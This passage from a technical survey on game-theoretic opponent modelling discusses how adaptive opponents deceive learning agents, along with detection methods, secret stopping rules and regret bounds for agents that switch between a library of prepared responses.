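An opponent can exploit some agents even without seeing their responses. Suppose an agent counts how often each tactic has appeared, plays the response that would have earned the most against that record, and learns each tactic correctly after the round. It plays R unless one tactic makes up more than 60% of the record, so the opponent keeps the share of T2 close to 60%. When the share is at or below 60%, the agent plays R, the opponent plays T2, and the agent earns 6. When the share is above 60%, the agent plays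 B2, the opponent plays T1, and the agent earns nothing. The opponent plays T2 in three rounds out of five, so the agent averages 3.6, even though R was in its library the whole time.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of exploitation from the deceiver's side. The learners in the paper respond only to counts of the deceiver's past actions, which makes sense if those actions come from a fixed distribution. The deception bonus is how much more the deceiver earns from its best sequence of actions than from the best fixed mixed strategy it could announce in advance. In one of the paper's games, where no payoff exceeds 1, the deceiver earns about half a point a round by alternating between two actions, while honest play earns 0, so the bonus grows in proportion to the length of the game. In the running example, an opponent that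 announced its mix could hold the agent to 6, so its bonus against the counting agent is 2.4 a round.

Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that finding the best deception against such a learner is NP-hard, even approximately and even in zero-sum games. This gives the agent little protection against an opponent with only a handful of tactics, because they also give exact algorithms for games with few actions. The agent is safer in a game where one response is best against every tactic, because it has nothing to learn and so the opponent cannot mislead it.

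### Being taught and then exploited

More generally, an opponent can play one strategy for a while to trick an exploiter and then exploit it in turn. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) calls this the get-taught-and-exploited problem, a term from a 2007 article by Sandholm.

Chang and Kaelbling used this trick before it was named. In *Playing is believing*, they built a program that uses it against learners that improve in small steps. They analysed matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match, the other wins if they differ, and equilibrium play earns 0. Their program wins if the coins differ. While the learner favours heads, the program plays tails every time and gains an average of 1/2 a round. The learner drifts towards tails, and once it plays tails more than half the time, the program starts to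 lose. The program then moves only gradually towards heads, losing an average of 1/6 a round, until the learner plays tails every time. At that point the program switches to heads every time, and the cycle repeats with the sides reversed.

The two halves of the cycle last equally long, so in theory the program averages 1/6 a round. In the experiment it averaged 0.08, because it had to estimate the learner's policy and speed from past play. The losing half is needed to teach the learner, which would otherwise stay near the even point, where the program can win almost nothing.

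In the running example, the opponent loses 4 points compared with equilibrium play in each round it lets the agent earn 10, and gains 6 in each round the agent earns 0. To gain overall, it must deceive the agent for more than two rounds for every three it spends teaching. If the stakes vary, the opponent sacrifices much less relative to what it can gain, because it can teach when the stakes are low. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until money is at stake. If three rounds count tenfold and the opponent knows which, it loses 40 points by teaching for ten ordinary rounds and gains 180 by deceiving the agent in those three.

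### Modelling an opponent that models the agent

The opponent that always answers the last response is itself easy to predict. An agent that knows its rule can alternate between B1 and B2 and earn 10 every round. Bayes-ToMoP, which Yang, Hao and colleagues describe in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, looks for this kind of advantage. (ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe.)

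The agent keeps an ordinary belief β over the opponent's tactics, as in Bayesian policy reuse. It also keeps a second belief, about which response the opponent expects it to play. Each episode has four steps:

1. Predict the tactic ĵ that the opponent would choose if it held that expectation and used Bayesian policy reuse itself.
2. Combine the two levels, giving weight c to ĵ and weight 1 − c to β.
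3. Choose a response for this combined belief and follow it for the episode.
4. Update both beliefs from the two sides' returns, and adjust c according to the recent win rate.

In a zero-sum game the agent can work out the opponent's return from its own.

The rule for c is closer to a switch than to a gradual weighting. With the published settings, c is at least 0.7 when the win rate is steady or rising, and any fall in the win rate cuts c by at least 90%. If the win rate drops to 0.7 or below, the agent stops using the prediction, or resumes using it if it had already stopped.

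Yang and colleagues tested the method in soccer on a seven-by-seven grid, where the opponent had six policies. The table gives win rates. The "reasoning" opponent uses Bayesian policy reuse, the "switching" opponent picks policies at random, and the last opponent alternates between these two behaviours.

| Agent | Reasoning opponent | Switching opponent | Alternating opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian policy reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
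| DRON | 74.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

The extra level of reasoning raises the agent's score by 25 points or more against the reasoning opponent. It lowers the score by about one point against the simple switcher, because Bayes-ToMoP takes longer to detect that this opponent isn't modelling it. But the reasoning opponent followed exactly the procedure that the agent attributed to it, so the table shows the benefit of modelling an opponent's reasoning correctly. It includes no opponent that reasons differently or one step further.

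According to the theorem given for Bayes-ToMoP, if the opponent plays a strategy from the known library, the method can detect that strategy with probability 1 and selects an optimal response to it. The proof is that the belief in the true strategy rises after every observation and must therefore converge to 1, but the belief doesn't always rise. A misleading result lowers it, as a wrong report from the scout does in the running example. If the agent plays R and observes only its payoff, the belief doesn't change, because R earns 6 against both tactics.

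A sound version of the theorem would have to assume that the opponent keeps one tactic indefinitely and that the agent keeps playing responses whose results distinguish that tactic from the others. Even then, convergence in the limit would not bound the detection delay. The corrected theorem would therefore not cover the opponents in the table, all of which change tactics.

### Where the regress stops

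If the agent can model an opponent that models the agent, the opponent can model that reasoning too. In the running example, an opponent that expects B1 plays T2. An agent that foresees this plays B2, an opponent that foresees that plays T1, and an agent that reasons one step deeper plays B1 again. The choices repeat every four steps, so reasoning deeper helps only if a player is exactly the right number of steps ahead. For example, an agent that reasons through the full cycle and returns to B1 earns nothing against an opponent that took one step and plays T2.

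Yang and colleagues stop at level 1, citing a 2013 simulation study by de Weerd and colleagues that found no additional benefit from levels deeper than 2. That finding doesn't rule out a benefit from level 2, and because the study used simulated players, it doesn't show that a real adversary will stop at level 2.

Equilibrium play ends the regress because it doesn't depend on a prediction. R earns 6 whatever the opponent believes about the agent. An agent that wants more than 6 has to predict the opponent, and it may misjudge how far ahead the opponent is thinking.

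Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, address the same problem, that an agent with a limited depth of reasoning can't correctly model an opponent that reasons more deeply. The agent may still notice that the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any of its models, and when it does, it drops its beliefs and adopts a defensive policy. They tested this in games including the repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Refusing costs the agent money in that round, but the threat of refusal makes manipulation less profitable for the opponent. With this mechanism, the deeper player exploited the agent less and the outcomes were more equal.

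An agent in the running example could look for changes in the opponent's tactic that come suspiciously soon after its own. If an oblivious opponent changes tactic once every 20 rounds on average, the probability that it changes exactly one round after the agent three times in a row is 1 in 8,000. An agent with d = 3 that went back to R after three such changes would have lost 42 points compared with playing R throughout.

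Alon and colleagues concede that a deeper opponent can learn to manipulate the detector as well, though it has less freedom to exploit the agent. In the arithmetic here, too, the opponent can avoid suspicion by waiting longer before it switches, but if it waits four rounds, the agent already averages 5.7.

### When practice results can't be trusted

An opponent that responds to the agent also makes the agent's past results less reliable as evidence of how well its own responses work. Lyu and Xu, in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, ask when a player can trust a strategy that has been winning. The player tries out strategies in practice games and may end the practice after any of them. It then either commits to a strategy for the next game (selects it) or declines to choose one (abstains). Only that next game counts, and the opponent may adapt after every practice game,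 including the last.

They illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent goes first and takes two of the eight stones. If the player then takes two, four are left, and the opponent can win only by taking one. If the player takes one, five are left, and the opponent can win only by taking two. The player's two strategies therefore rely on mistakes in different positions, and the opponent makes each mistake less often the more often it faces that position.

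Suppose the opponent errs with probability 0.8 at first, and each visit to the position multiplies this by 0.99. After 20 games the player has won 73% on average, but its chance of winning the next one is only 65%. A player that needs a 70% chance would wrongly conclude from its record that it still has one.

An opponent that adapts deliberately can do far more damage. If the player selects a strategy after ten straight wins, the opponent can lose ten games and then stop making the mistake that let the player win. Lyu and Xu prove that every stopping rule based only on outcomes has this weakness. Let the target q be the lowest acceptable chance of winning the next game, and let ε be the highest acceptable probability of selecting a strategy that falls short of q.

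Any such rule can face two opponents that play identically until it stops. The first never changes, and the strategy really is good enough against it. The second repairs its weakness at the moment the rule stops. The games up to that moment look the same, so the player selects the strategy equally often against both, but every selection against the second is wrong. A rule that selects wrongly with probability at most ε must therefore also select the strategy with probability at most ε against the first opponent. Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to select or abstain doesn't help, because the player has to keep the stopping time itself secret.

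Their remedy, SPAR, draws a secret threshold U at random between 0 and 1 before play. It then accumulates evidence as follows:

1. Start a running likelihood ratio at a small cap κ. This ratio compares a win probability slightly above q with q itself, so it rises after a win and falls after a loss.
2. Whenever the ratio goes above κ, reset it to κ and add the excess to a total S.
3. Select the strategy as soon as S reaches U.

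For example, if q is 0.6 and the higher win probability is 0.65, a win multiplies the ratio by 0.65/0.6, or 1.083, and a loss multiplies it by 0.35/0.4, or 0.875. With κ = 0.03, a win when the ratio is at the cap adds 0.0025 to S. After a loss, the next win adds nothing, because the ratio is still below the cap.

Since U is uniform, the probability that SPAR has already stopped equals S until S reaches 1. The opponent can work out S from the outcomes but can't tell whether the next small increase will reach U. The cap also ensures that, starting with the game in which the opponent repairs its weakness, S grows by at most ε in total on average, so the probability of a wrong selection is at most ε.

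The test has to be long to keep its stopping point secret. An opponent could decide beforehand to repair its weakness right after game n, for any n, so the player must select its strategy at that point with probability at most ε. To select a good strategy with probability 1 − ε overall, the player needs at least (1 − ε)/ε possible stopping points, which is 19 for ε = 0.05 and 999 for ε = 0.001.

Against an opponent that never changes, the evidence from separate games multiplies, so each tenfold cut in the error rate takes only a fixed number of extra games. The required number then grows as log(1/ε). Against an adaptive opponent it grows as 1/ε, because no amount of earlier evidence can reveal a repair that comes after the last practice game. The full requirement is of order

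q(1 − q) / (εΔ²)

games, where Δ is the strategy's initial margin above the target. The strategy must also keep enough of its margin for about that long.

The constants are large. For q = 0.6 and Δ = ε = 0.05, the lower bound is 120 games, while the version of SPAR in the proof may need up to 102,400. The guarantee of success also requires a margin that shrinks slowly enough to last about 250,000 games. In two sets of simulations with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 96,000 games, SPAR with a preliminary screening stage stopped much sooner, after about 15,000 and 13,400 games on average, and selected correctly in 94.5% and 96.7% of runs.

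In a third set, where the opponent improved after a certain number of losses, SPAR was right in 97.1% of runs and an ordinary likelihood-ratio test in 53.3%. Part of the gap arises because the ordinary test was set to detect a win rate of 0.65, while the strategy's win rate was 0.62 for most of the run. At that rate, the test's evidence shrinks on average even though the strategy is above the target.

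The rock-paper-scissors results show that an agent may have few useful strategies to select from. Lyu and Xu used recorded matches between 21 people and a bot that keeps three counts for its opponent: how often the person plays the same move again, how often they change to the one that would have beaten it, and how often they change to the one it would have beaten. The bot predicts that the player will make the most frequent of these three choices again, and plays to beat it. The replays start from the bot's counts after round 100, with the three choices as the candidate strategies. When one choice has a clearly higher count than the others, exactly one choice wins every round. Using that winning choice raises its count until it equals the highest, and after that the bot predicts it.

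With a target of 0.55 and 80 practice rounds, the screened version of SPAR made a correct selection in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for the likelihood-ratio test. With 200 rounds, SPAR's figure fell to 1.6% and the other methods always abstained. The larger budget lengthened the first screen from 2 rounds to 32, which gave the bot time to learn the strategy under test.

SPAR's guarantee doesn't hold against an opponent that moves back and forth between tactics. It assumes that a repaired weakness stays repaired while the player keeps the same strategy, but B1 starts winning again whenever the opponent returns to T1. The negative results still apply, because a rule that works against a wider class of opponents must also work against a narrower class within it. An agent facing a responsive switcher therefore can't rely on a predictable test or use fewer games than those results require.

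### What a designer can do

The agent can respond by randomising. If it tosses a coin between B1 and B2 every round, the opponent can't predict its choice, but the guarantee of 5 is worth having only in a game with no good robust response. The coin toss also gives up everything the agent could gain from recognising tactics. Randomising only the moment of a switch keeps some of that gain and stops an opponent from preparing for the switch, but it requires the long tests just described. It doesn't help against an opponent that waits to see the switch and then reacts.

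A designer can also limit the risk in each round by having the agent play the response to the recognised tactic with probability b and R otherwise. With d = 3, the agent earns 6 − 3.5b against the opponent that answers each change after one round, and 6 + 2.5b against an oblivious opponent with phases of 20 rounds. Lowering b again shrinks the loss and the gain in proportion, so the best b depends on how likely the opponent is to be responsive.

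The agent can instead cap its total loss relative to R. If it learns the opponent's tactic after each round, it can compare its earnings with R's 6 a round and return to R permanently before it falls more than 60 points behind. Over 1,000 rounds it then averages at least 5.94, whatever the opponent does. But an opponent can use up this allowance early. The quick switcher can do so in about 18 rounds, and even if it then plays T1 for the rest of the game, the agent earns only 6 a round.

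Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that risking only what the agent has already won can be unsafe, because those winnings may be luck. An agent that is $50 ahead after 50 rounds of a fair game may have been facing an equilibrium player all along, and if it then takes risks, its expected result over the whole match can be negative. Safe exploitation methods such as RWYWE avoid this problem by basing the agent's credit on expected winnings.

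The agent's remaining option is to fall back on a robust response when something looks wrong. Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest exploiting an opponent only while the win rate is above some threshold, and playing the equilibrium strategy otherwise. Too much caution can greatly reduce winnings against weak players. Their equilibrium program won 0.55 small bets a hand from one weak poker program, while a version that began exploiting that opponent after 1,000 hands won 1.05. An opponent can also manipulate a threshold by losing on purpose to keep the agent's win rate above it until the stakes rise. If the agent instead relies on an alarm, an opponent that is about to become predictable can trigger it deliberately, and the agent then collects 6 a round from R when B1 would have earned 10.

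## What can be guaranteed over many rounds

An agent that returns to R for good before it falls 60 points behind has a guarantee against every opponent, but it may have to stop switching early. Online learning, the theory of repeated decisions, provides guarantees for agents that keep switching, in the form of a limit on their total regret relative to a benchmark over K rounds. If the limit grows more slowly than K, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually does about as well as the benchmark. The usefulness of this guarantee therefore depends on which benchmark is chosen.

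### Four benchmarks on one game

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give the example of K games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock in the first half and paper in the second. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

| Type of regret | Benchmark | Benchmark's total score |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-value | Equilibrium play, each action with probability 1/3 | 0 on average |
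| External | The best fixed action in hindsight, paper | K/2 |
| Switching | The best sequence with one change, paper then scissors | K |
| Policy | The best fixed policy, given how the opponent would have reacted to it | Depends on the opponent |

If the opponent chose its moves in advance, policy regret equals external regret. Suppose instead that it opens with rock and then always plays whatever beats the agent's previous move. An agent that plays scissors for the first half and rock for the second will face rock up to game K/2 + 1 and paper after that. It ties one game and loses the rest, scoring −(K − 1). Paper would have scored K/2 + 1 against those same moves, so the external regret is 3K/2. But if the agent had actually played paper throughout, it would have faced scissors from the second game on and scored −(K − 2). No other fixed action does better, so the policy regret is only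 1.

Low policy regret therefore does not indicate success if all the benchmark policies are bad. Equilibrium play would have averaged 0 against this opponent, and a policy that remembers its own last move could have won every game. Adding the equilibrium policy to the benchmark class raises the regret to about K, and adding the policy with memory raises it to about 2K.

In the running example, R is the best fixed response to an opponent that spends half its time on each tactic, so the external benchmark is 6, the same as the value of the game. An agent with no external regret may therefore do no better than R. Only the switching benchmark, which is 10, measures how well the agent follows the opponent's changes of tactic.

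### Exponential weights and fixed share

The standard algorithm for external regret is exponential weights. It requires the agent to learn after every round what each of its n responses would have earned, which it can work out if it learns the opponent's tactic. The agent first converts payoffs to losses between 0 and 1; in the running example, the loss is 1 minus a tenth of the payoff. Every response starts with weight 1, and each round has two steps:

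1. Choose a response at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. Multiply each response's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss in this round and η is a fixed learning rate.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at n. After K rounds it is at least the weight of the best response, which is e^(−ηL*) if that response's total loss is L*. In a round where the agent's expected loss is a, the total weight shrinks at least by the factor e^(−ηa + η²/8). Comparing the two gives

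regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηK/8,

which equals √(K ln n / 2) for the best choice of η. With three responses and 10,000 rounds, this allows a loss of 0.074 points a round on the running example's ten-point scale. The agent therefore averages at least 5.93, because R would have earned 6. This also holds against a responsive opponent, provided it picks its tactic without knowing the agent's current random choice. An opponent could hold the agent that always played the response with the best record to 3.6, so the random choice matters a great deal.

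Exponential weights adapts slowly when the opponent switches tactics, for the same reason as plain Bayesian updating. In rock-paper-scissors, scissors falls K points behind paper in the first half and makes up only K/2 in the second, so the agent keeps playing paper almost to the end and scores about K/2.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, corrected this with a small change now known as fixed share. After the weights have been scaled to probabilities p̃_i, each response gives up a fraction α, and all the responses share the total equally:

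p_i = (1 − α) p̃_i + α/n.

No response's weight can then fall below α/n, so a low-weight response can recover quickly. The step works like the switch probability in the belief update, with e^(−ηℓ) in place of the likelihood of a report.

Fixed share is equivalent to running exponential weights on every possible sequence of responses, with less initial weight on sequences that change more often. The agent never has to list the sequences. Suppose the benchmark is the best sequence with L phases. Herbster and Warmuth bound the extra loss by a term of order (L − 1) log n + (L − 1) log(K/(L − 1)), for losses such as squared error, where a forecaster can average its experts' predictions. An agent that has to follow one response at a time can't average. If it sets α and η for the right L, its regret is at most

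√[ (KL/2) (1 + ln(nK/L)) ].

When phases last N = K/L rounds on average, the regret per round is at most √[(1 + ln(nN))/(2N)], however long the match is. In the running example, fixed share guarantees an average of 8.17 for phases of 100 rounds and 6.43 for phases of 20. It guarantees more than R's 6 a round when phases last longer than about 15 rounds. With the settings for 100-round phases, B2 becomes the most likely choice seven rounds after a change from T1 to T2. The same settings guarantee about 5 a round against any opponent, so the agent could earn about one point a round less than with R.

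These figures assume that the agent learns the true tactic after each round, but if the opponent is oblivious, the agent can use the scout's reports instead. Let x be 1 after "south" and 0 after "north". Then (x − 0.2)/0.6 averages 1 under T2 and 0 under T1, so the agent can use it to estimate what each response would have earned. The estimates vary more than the true payoffs, which multiplies the bound by 5/3. The guarantee for 100-round phases drops to 6.95, and phases must last more than about 53 rounds for it to exceed 6. The exact averages given earlier were much higher. For example, an agent that changed its response after two contrary reports earned 8.26 when phases averaged 20 rounds. But those averages applied to one random switching rule, while the guarantee covers every schedule with the same number of phases.

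### When each switch has a cost

Changing response can itself lower the agent's payoff. Blue's robots, for instance, lose time crossing the field when they go from attack to defence. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) gives the agent a penalty of 1 for every change of action and compares its performance with that of the best fixed action. If the agent learns what every action would have earned, the penalty makes little difference, because known algorithms that rarely change action still have regret of order √(K log n).

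The charge matters much more under bandit feedback, where the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. Without a charge, regret is of order √(nK). With a charge, the simplest remedy is to keep each action for a block of B rounds. The agent then makes K/B decisions, each affecting up to B in payoff, so its regret before charges is about √(nKB), and the charges add at most K/B. These two terms are equal when B = (K/n)^(1/3), which gives a total of order n^(1/3) K^(2/3). With three responses and 10,000 rounds, that is about 670, compared with 170 without the charge.

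Dekel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than this by more than logarithmic factors. In their construction, all actions' losses rise and fall together, but one action's loss is always lower than the rest by a gap of about K^(−1/3). An agent that sees a low loss can't tell whether it picked the better action or the common level is low. It can find out only by switching actions and comparing their losses. Detecting the gap takes about K^(2/3) switches, and an agent that makes fewer loses about K^(2/3) by playing the wrong action.

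Dekel and colleagues vary the common level using a random walk with steps on many time scales. The level at round t is the level at an earlier round plus fresh noise, and that earlier round is t minus the largest power of 2 that divides t. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176. If the level were independent noise instead, the agent could average it out by playing each action for one long block, which takes very few switches. An ordinary random walk would prevent this but would soon leave the range from 0 to 1. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) had already proved a lower bound of order K^(2/3), but for losses that may drift outside a fixed range.

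Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the remaining logarithmic factor. For large K, the best possible regret is of order

n^(1/3) K^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + K/n),

so simple blocks are not quite optimal. Gan's algorithm changes action up to four times in each block, at random moments, and gives the most weight to the losses just before and after a change. The common level has had little time to move between those rounds, so they give the clearest comparison. The improvement is only logarithmic, and Gan's proof assumes an oblivious opponent.

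A switching cost is also the simplest case of an opponent with memory, since the agent's loss depends on its last action as well as its current one. Dekel and colleagues' lower bound therefore applies to policy regret too. With bandit feedback, an agent can't in general achieve policy regret below order K^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, against an opponent that remembers even one earlier action.

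### Markov games: what the agent needs to see

In a Markov game, one round is a whole episode of H steps. The agent sees what the opponent did along the path that play took, but not what the opponent would have done elsewhere. The agent therefore can't work out what its other policies would have earned, which it needs to know to use exponential weights.

Liu, Wang and Jin show that this gap can be enormous. They study zero-sum games in which the agent sees the state and the opponent's actions, and they compare it with the best fixed Markov policy in hindsight. In one such game, with a number of states and actions proportional to H, the opponent draws one of H Markov policies at random before each episode. If the agent doesn't know the set of policies, its regret is at least of order

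min(K, 2^H) / H.

With 30-step episodes, regret can therefore grow in proportion to K for the first billion episodes, even against an oblivious opponent with only 30 policies.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a game. In a latent Markov decision process, nature secretly picks one of several environments at the start of each episode, and the agent must act without knowing which. Liu, Wang and Jin let the opponent play the part of nature, with one policy for each environment. Every step of the original problem becomes two steps of the game:

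1. The agent takes action a in state s, and the game moves to a state that records the pair (s, a).
2. The opponent chooses the next state and a reward of 0 or 1, with the probabilities of the environment it drew.

The opponent's policies are Markov because they depend only on the recorded pair. The agent sees exactly what it would have seen in the latent problem, so an algorithm with low regret in every such game would also solve every latent problem efficiently. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can do this, because some latent problems behave like combination locks, where the agent learns almost nothing until it tries the right sequence of actions.

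The outlook is much better if the opponent reveals its full policy after each episode. Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm, OP-EXP3, then runs exponential weights over a list of M benchmark policies. It estimates what each would have earned against the revealed policy, and estimates generously where it has little data about the game. Apart from logarithms in the second term, its regret is of order

√(K H² log M) + √(K S² A H⁴),

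where S is the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The opponent's policies can be arbitrary. M can also be very large, because only its logarithm counts, so the list can include every deterministic Markov policy.

Comparing the agent with every history-dependent policy is harder. Liu, Wang and Jin give a second algorithm for this. Its regret still grows as √K if the opponent uses only a few different policies, even if the agent doesn't know them in advance. With 2^H possible opponent policies, the regret is again exponential. In their example, the agent wins only by matching the opponent's last move, and the opponent draws every move of its policy at random. No agent can predict the last move, but a policy chosen in hindsight can identify each episode from the earlier moves and play the matching last move, so regret against such a strong benchmark mostly measures luck.

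A planner that knows the library of tactics avoids the exponential lower bound, which depends on the agent not knowing them. If it also has an exact simulator, it avoids the second term of the OP-EXP3 bound, which comes from having to learn the game. Suppose blue has five prepared policies for capture the flag, knows the average score of every pairing, and learns after each game which tactic red used. Over 1,000 games, exponential weights guarantees that blue averages at most 28 points a game less than the best of the five policies, on a 1,000-point scale. If red's tactic is hard to identify from a single game, blue needs an estimate like the one from the scout's reports, and the bound gets worse.

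Computation can still be hard when the agent knows the opponent's possible tactics. Liu, Wang and Jin consider an agent that knows the game and the set of Markov policies the opponent chooses from, and after each episode sees which one the opponent used. The size of this set is proportional to H. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than K and only polynomially with the size of the game, unless all NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, which hardly anyone believes.

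The proof relies on 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy a list of three-part clauses. Roughly, each clause becomes one opponent policy, and the agent sets one variable per step without knowing which clause it faces. The best single policy is then the assignment that satisfies the most clauses, which is hard to find. A planner therefore can't expect to compute the best single policy against a mix of tactics in every game. Finding a best response to one Markov tactic only requires solving an ordinary Markov decision process, which is a good argument for preparing one response per tactic.

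### Regret that grows with the number of switches

Agents often don't see the opponent's actions. Liu, Luo and colleagues study this case for opponents that change policy only between episodes, with an agent that sees the state and its own reward. Low external regret against arbitrary opponents requires an exponential dependence on H in this setting, so they use a weaker benchmark, the empirical Nash value. This is the value of the game when the opponent is limited, in each state, to behaviour it showed there during the K episodes.

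In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent never played scissors. An agent that plays paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3 earns an average of 1/3 per round against either rock or paper, and no other mixture guarantees more. The benchmark is therefore K/3, between the Nash-value benchmark of 0 and the external benchmark of K/2. If the opponent never changes policy, the benchmark is the payoff of the best response to that policy.

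For an oblivious opponent with L phases, Liu, Luo and colleagues prove regret of order

min{ √K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK) },

ignoring logarithms and the size of the game. C measures the total distance between the opponent's policies and one fixed mixture of them, so it can be small even when the opponent makes many slight changes. The bound never exceeds order K^(2/3), and the algorithm needs to know neither C nor L. It keeps an overestimate of its own regret and restarts when this rises above what a fixed opponent could have caused. A restart of this kind is evidence that the opponent has changed policy. The appendix extends the result to responsive opponents.

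The result is less useful for a planner than the √(LK) term suggests. Once an opponent in the running example has used both T1 and T2, the empirical Nash value is 6, so the planner is only guaranteed to approach what R earns. An algorithm that Wei and Luo published in 2021 has regret of order √(LK) against a stronger benchmark, the best policy for each phase. Its benchmark and rate are the same as TSMG's, so it also needs long phases.

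### Policy regret against opponents that react

Except for policy regret, these benchmarks take the opponent's behaviour as given. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) was the first paper to study policy regret in Markov games. In its setting, the opponent chooses its policy for each episode by a rule that may depend on all the agent's policies so far, including the current one.

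Without further assumptions, the agent can't guarantee low policy regret. An opponent with unlimited memory can punish the agent in every later episode for the policy it used in the first, so policy regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. Limiting the opponent's memory to the agent's last m policies isn't enough, because the opponent's rule for responding to them may change between episodes. Even an opponent that ignores the agent can then recreate the latent decision problem and its exponential lower bound.

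If the rule is also fixed over time, each policy has a fixed value once the agent has kept to it for m episodes. But the opponent's reaction to one policy may be unrelated to its reaction to another, so the agent may have to try them all, and regret is at least of order min(K, M) for M policies. This makes learning impractical over the set of all Markov policies but is not a problem for a library of five. With m = 1, the agent can treat its n responses as the arms of a bandit, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that its policy regret is of order H√(nK). The K^(2/3) lower bound for opponents with memory does not apply here, because its proof uses losses that change from round to round.

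In the running example, B1 and B2 each have a value of 0 against an opponent that always counters the current response, while R has a value of 6, so the bandit learns to play R. If the opponent counters the previous response instead, the guarantee does not cover the gain from alternating between B1 and B2, because alternating is not a policy on the list.

To handle large policy sets, Nguyen-Tang and Arora add an assumption they call consistency. If two of the agent's policies do the same thing in some state at some step, the opponent must react to both in the same way there. The agent can then learn the opponent's reactions one state at a time, and policy regret grows as √K. For m above 1, the bound also depends on how rarely the game reaches its least accessible situations.

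They argue that a self-interested opponent would naturally behave consistently, but a best-responding opponent generally would not. For example, whether a red robot at midfield should attack depends on whether blue will leave its flag unguarded later. If two blue policies act the same way now but differ in whether they guard the flag later, red's best move now would differ too. An opponent that changes its whole tactic in response to the agent also violates the consistency assumption, so the bandit bound for a short list is more relevant against it.

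Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends the √K rate to players who can't see the state. The opponent again follows a fixed rule and remembers m policies. Two further conditions replace consistency and full observation:

- The opponent's reaction at each step changes only slightly if the agent's expected action at that step, as predicted from what the opponent has seen, changes slightly.
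- Short runs of the agent's observations are informative enough to tell different models of the game apart.

The proof also requires that the agent's class of models contains the true one and that no model gives an observable course of play a probability too close to zero. The agent keeps one policy for an epoch of up to 2, then 4, then 8 episodes, and so on, and ignores the first m − 1 episodes after each policy change while the opponent adjusts. It ends an epoch early if the data contradict the model it used to choose the policy. Without this test, the agent could follow one bad policy for a large share of the match. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound has the best possible dependence on K and on a measure of the models' complexity.

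The condition on the opponent's reactions has the same weakness as consistency. If two blue policies lead red to expect the same action at the current step, red has to react to both the same way, even if one abandons the flag later. The complexity measure also grows exponentially with the length of the observation runs, so the constants may be huge for a game like capture the flag.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, return to games without states and allow stronger benchmark policies, which can react to the history of play and change slowly over time. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout each earn 0.6 a round, compared with 0.2 for mutual defection. Judged by external regret, cooperating looks like a mistake, because constant defection would have earned more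 against the recorded cooperation. Tit-for-tat has low regret by their measure, which accounts for the retaliation that defection would have provoked.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that low regret is possible only if the benchmark doesn't change too fast and neither the benchmark nor the opponent has perfect memory. Limiting memory to the last few rounds is not enough, because a player can encode older information in its recent moves. They therefore assume that the influence of past play fades exponentially. If two histories agree on the last j rounds, the probabilities of the player's next action under the two may differ by at most a factor of 1 − γ^(j+1).

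This assumption severely restricts the opponent's tactics. One of the efficient algorithms limits γ to 1/8 in a two-player game. Taking j = 0, an opponent that attacks with probability 0.5 after one history must attack with a probability between 0.44 and 0.57 after every other, so it can hardly respond to the agent, let alone switch from all-out defence to all-out attack. The other efficient algorithm allows stronger reactions but needs the opponent's strategy to change slowly over time. An opponent that makes a large jump every hundred rounds changes too much in total. A third algorithm needs neither restriction, but it relies on a solver for optimisation problems that may be intractable.

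### Guarantees for a known library

Most of the results that cover a planner with n prepared responses are the older, simpler ones. The table applies to an agent that follows one response throughout each of K episodes, and it omits constants and the scale of the payoffs.

| What the agent learns after each episode | Opponent | Benchmark | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| What every response would have earned | Any | Best single response | √(K log n) |
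| What every response would have earned | Oblivious | Best sequence with L phases | √(LK log(nK/L)) |
| Its own return | Any | Best single response | √(nK) |
| Its own return, less a charge for each change | Oblivious | Best single response | n^(1/3) K^(2/3), less a logarithmic factor |
| Its own return | Reacts to the current response by a fixed rule | Best single response, including the reaction to it | √(nK) |

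None of these bounds applies directly to switching responses within an episode, because a response's payoff then depends on the positions that earlier responses led to. Monotone switching covers this case, but only if the opponent keeps to one tactic and the game has no element of chance.

A planner can avoid this by treating whole selectors as entries in the library. The entries might include R, a selector that changes after two contrary reports, and a selector that tracks a belief. Each can switch any number of times during an episode, but the agent chooses among them only between episodes. With ten entries and 1,000 episodes, exponential weights keeps the agent's average payoff per episode from falling short of the best entry's by more than 3.4% of the payoff range, if the agent can work out afterwards what each entry would have earned. The agent then doesn't have to decide in advance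 whether switching will beat a fixed policy. Against a responsive opponent, though, the comparison again takes the opponent's recorded behaviour as given, so it can misjudge an entry that would have provoked different behaviour.

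## Building the library and testing beyond it

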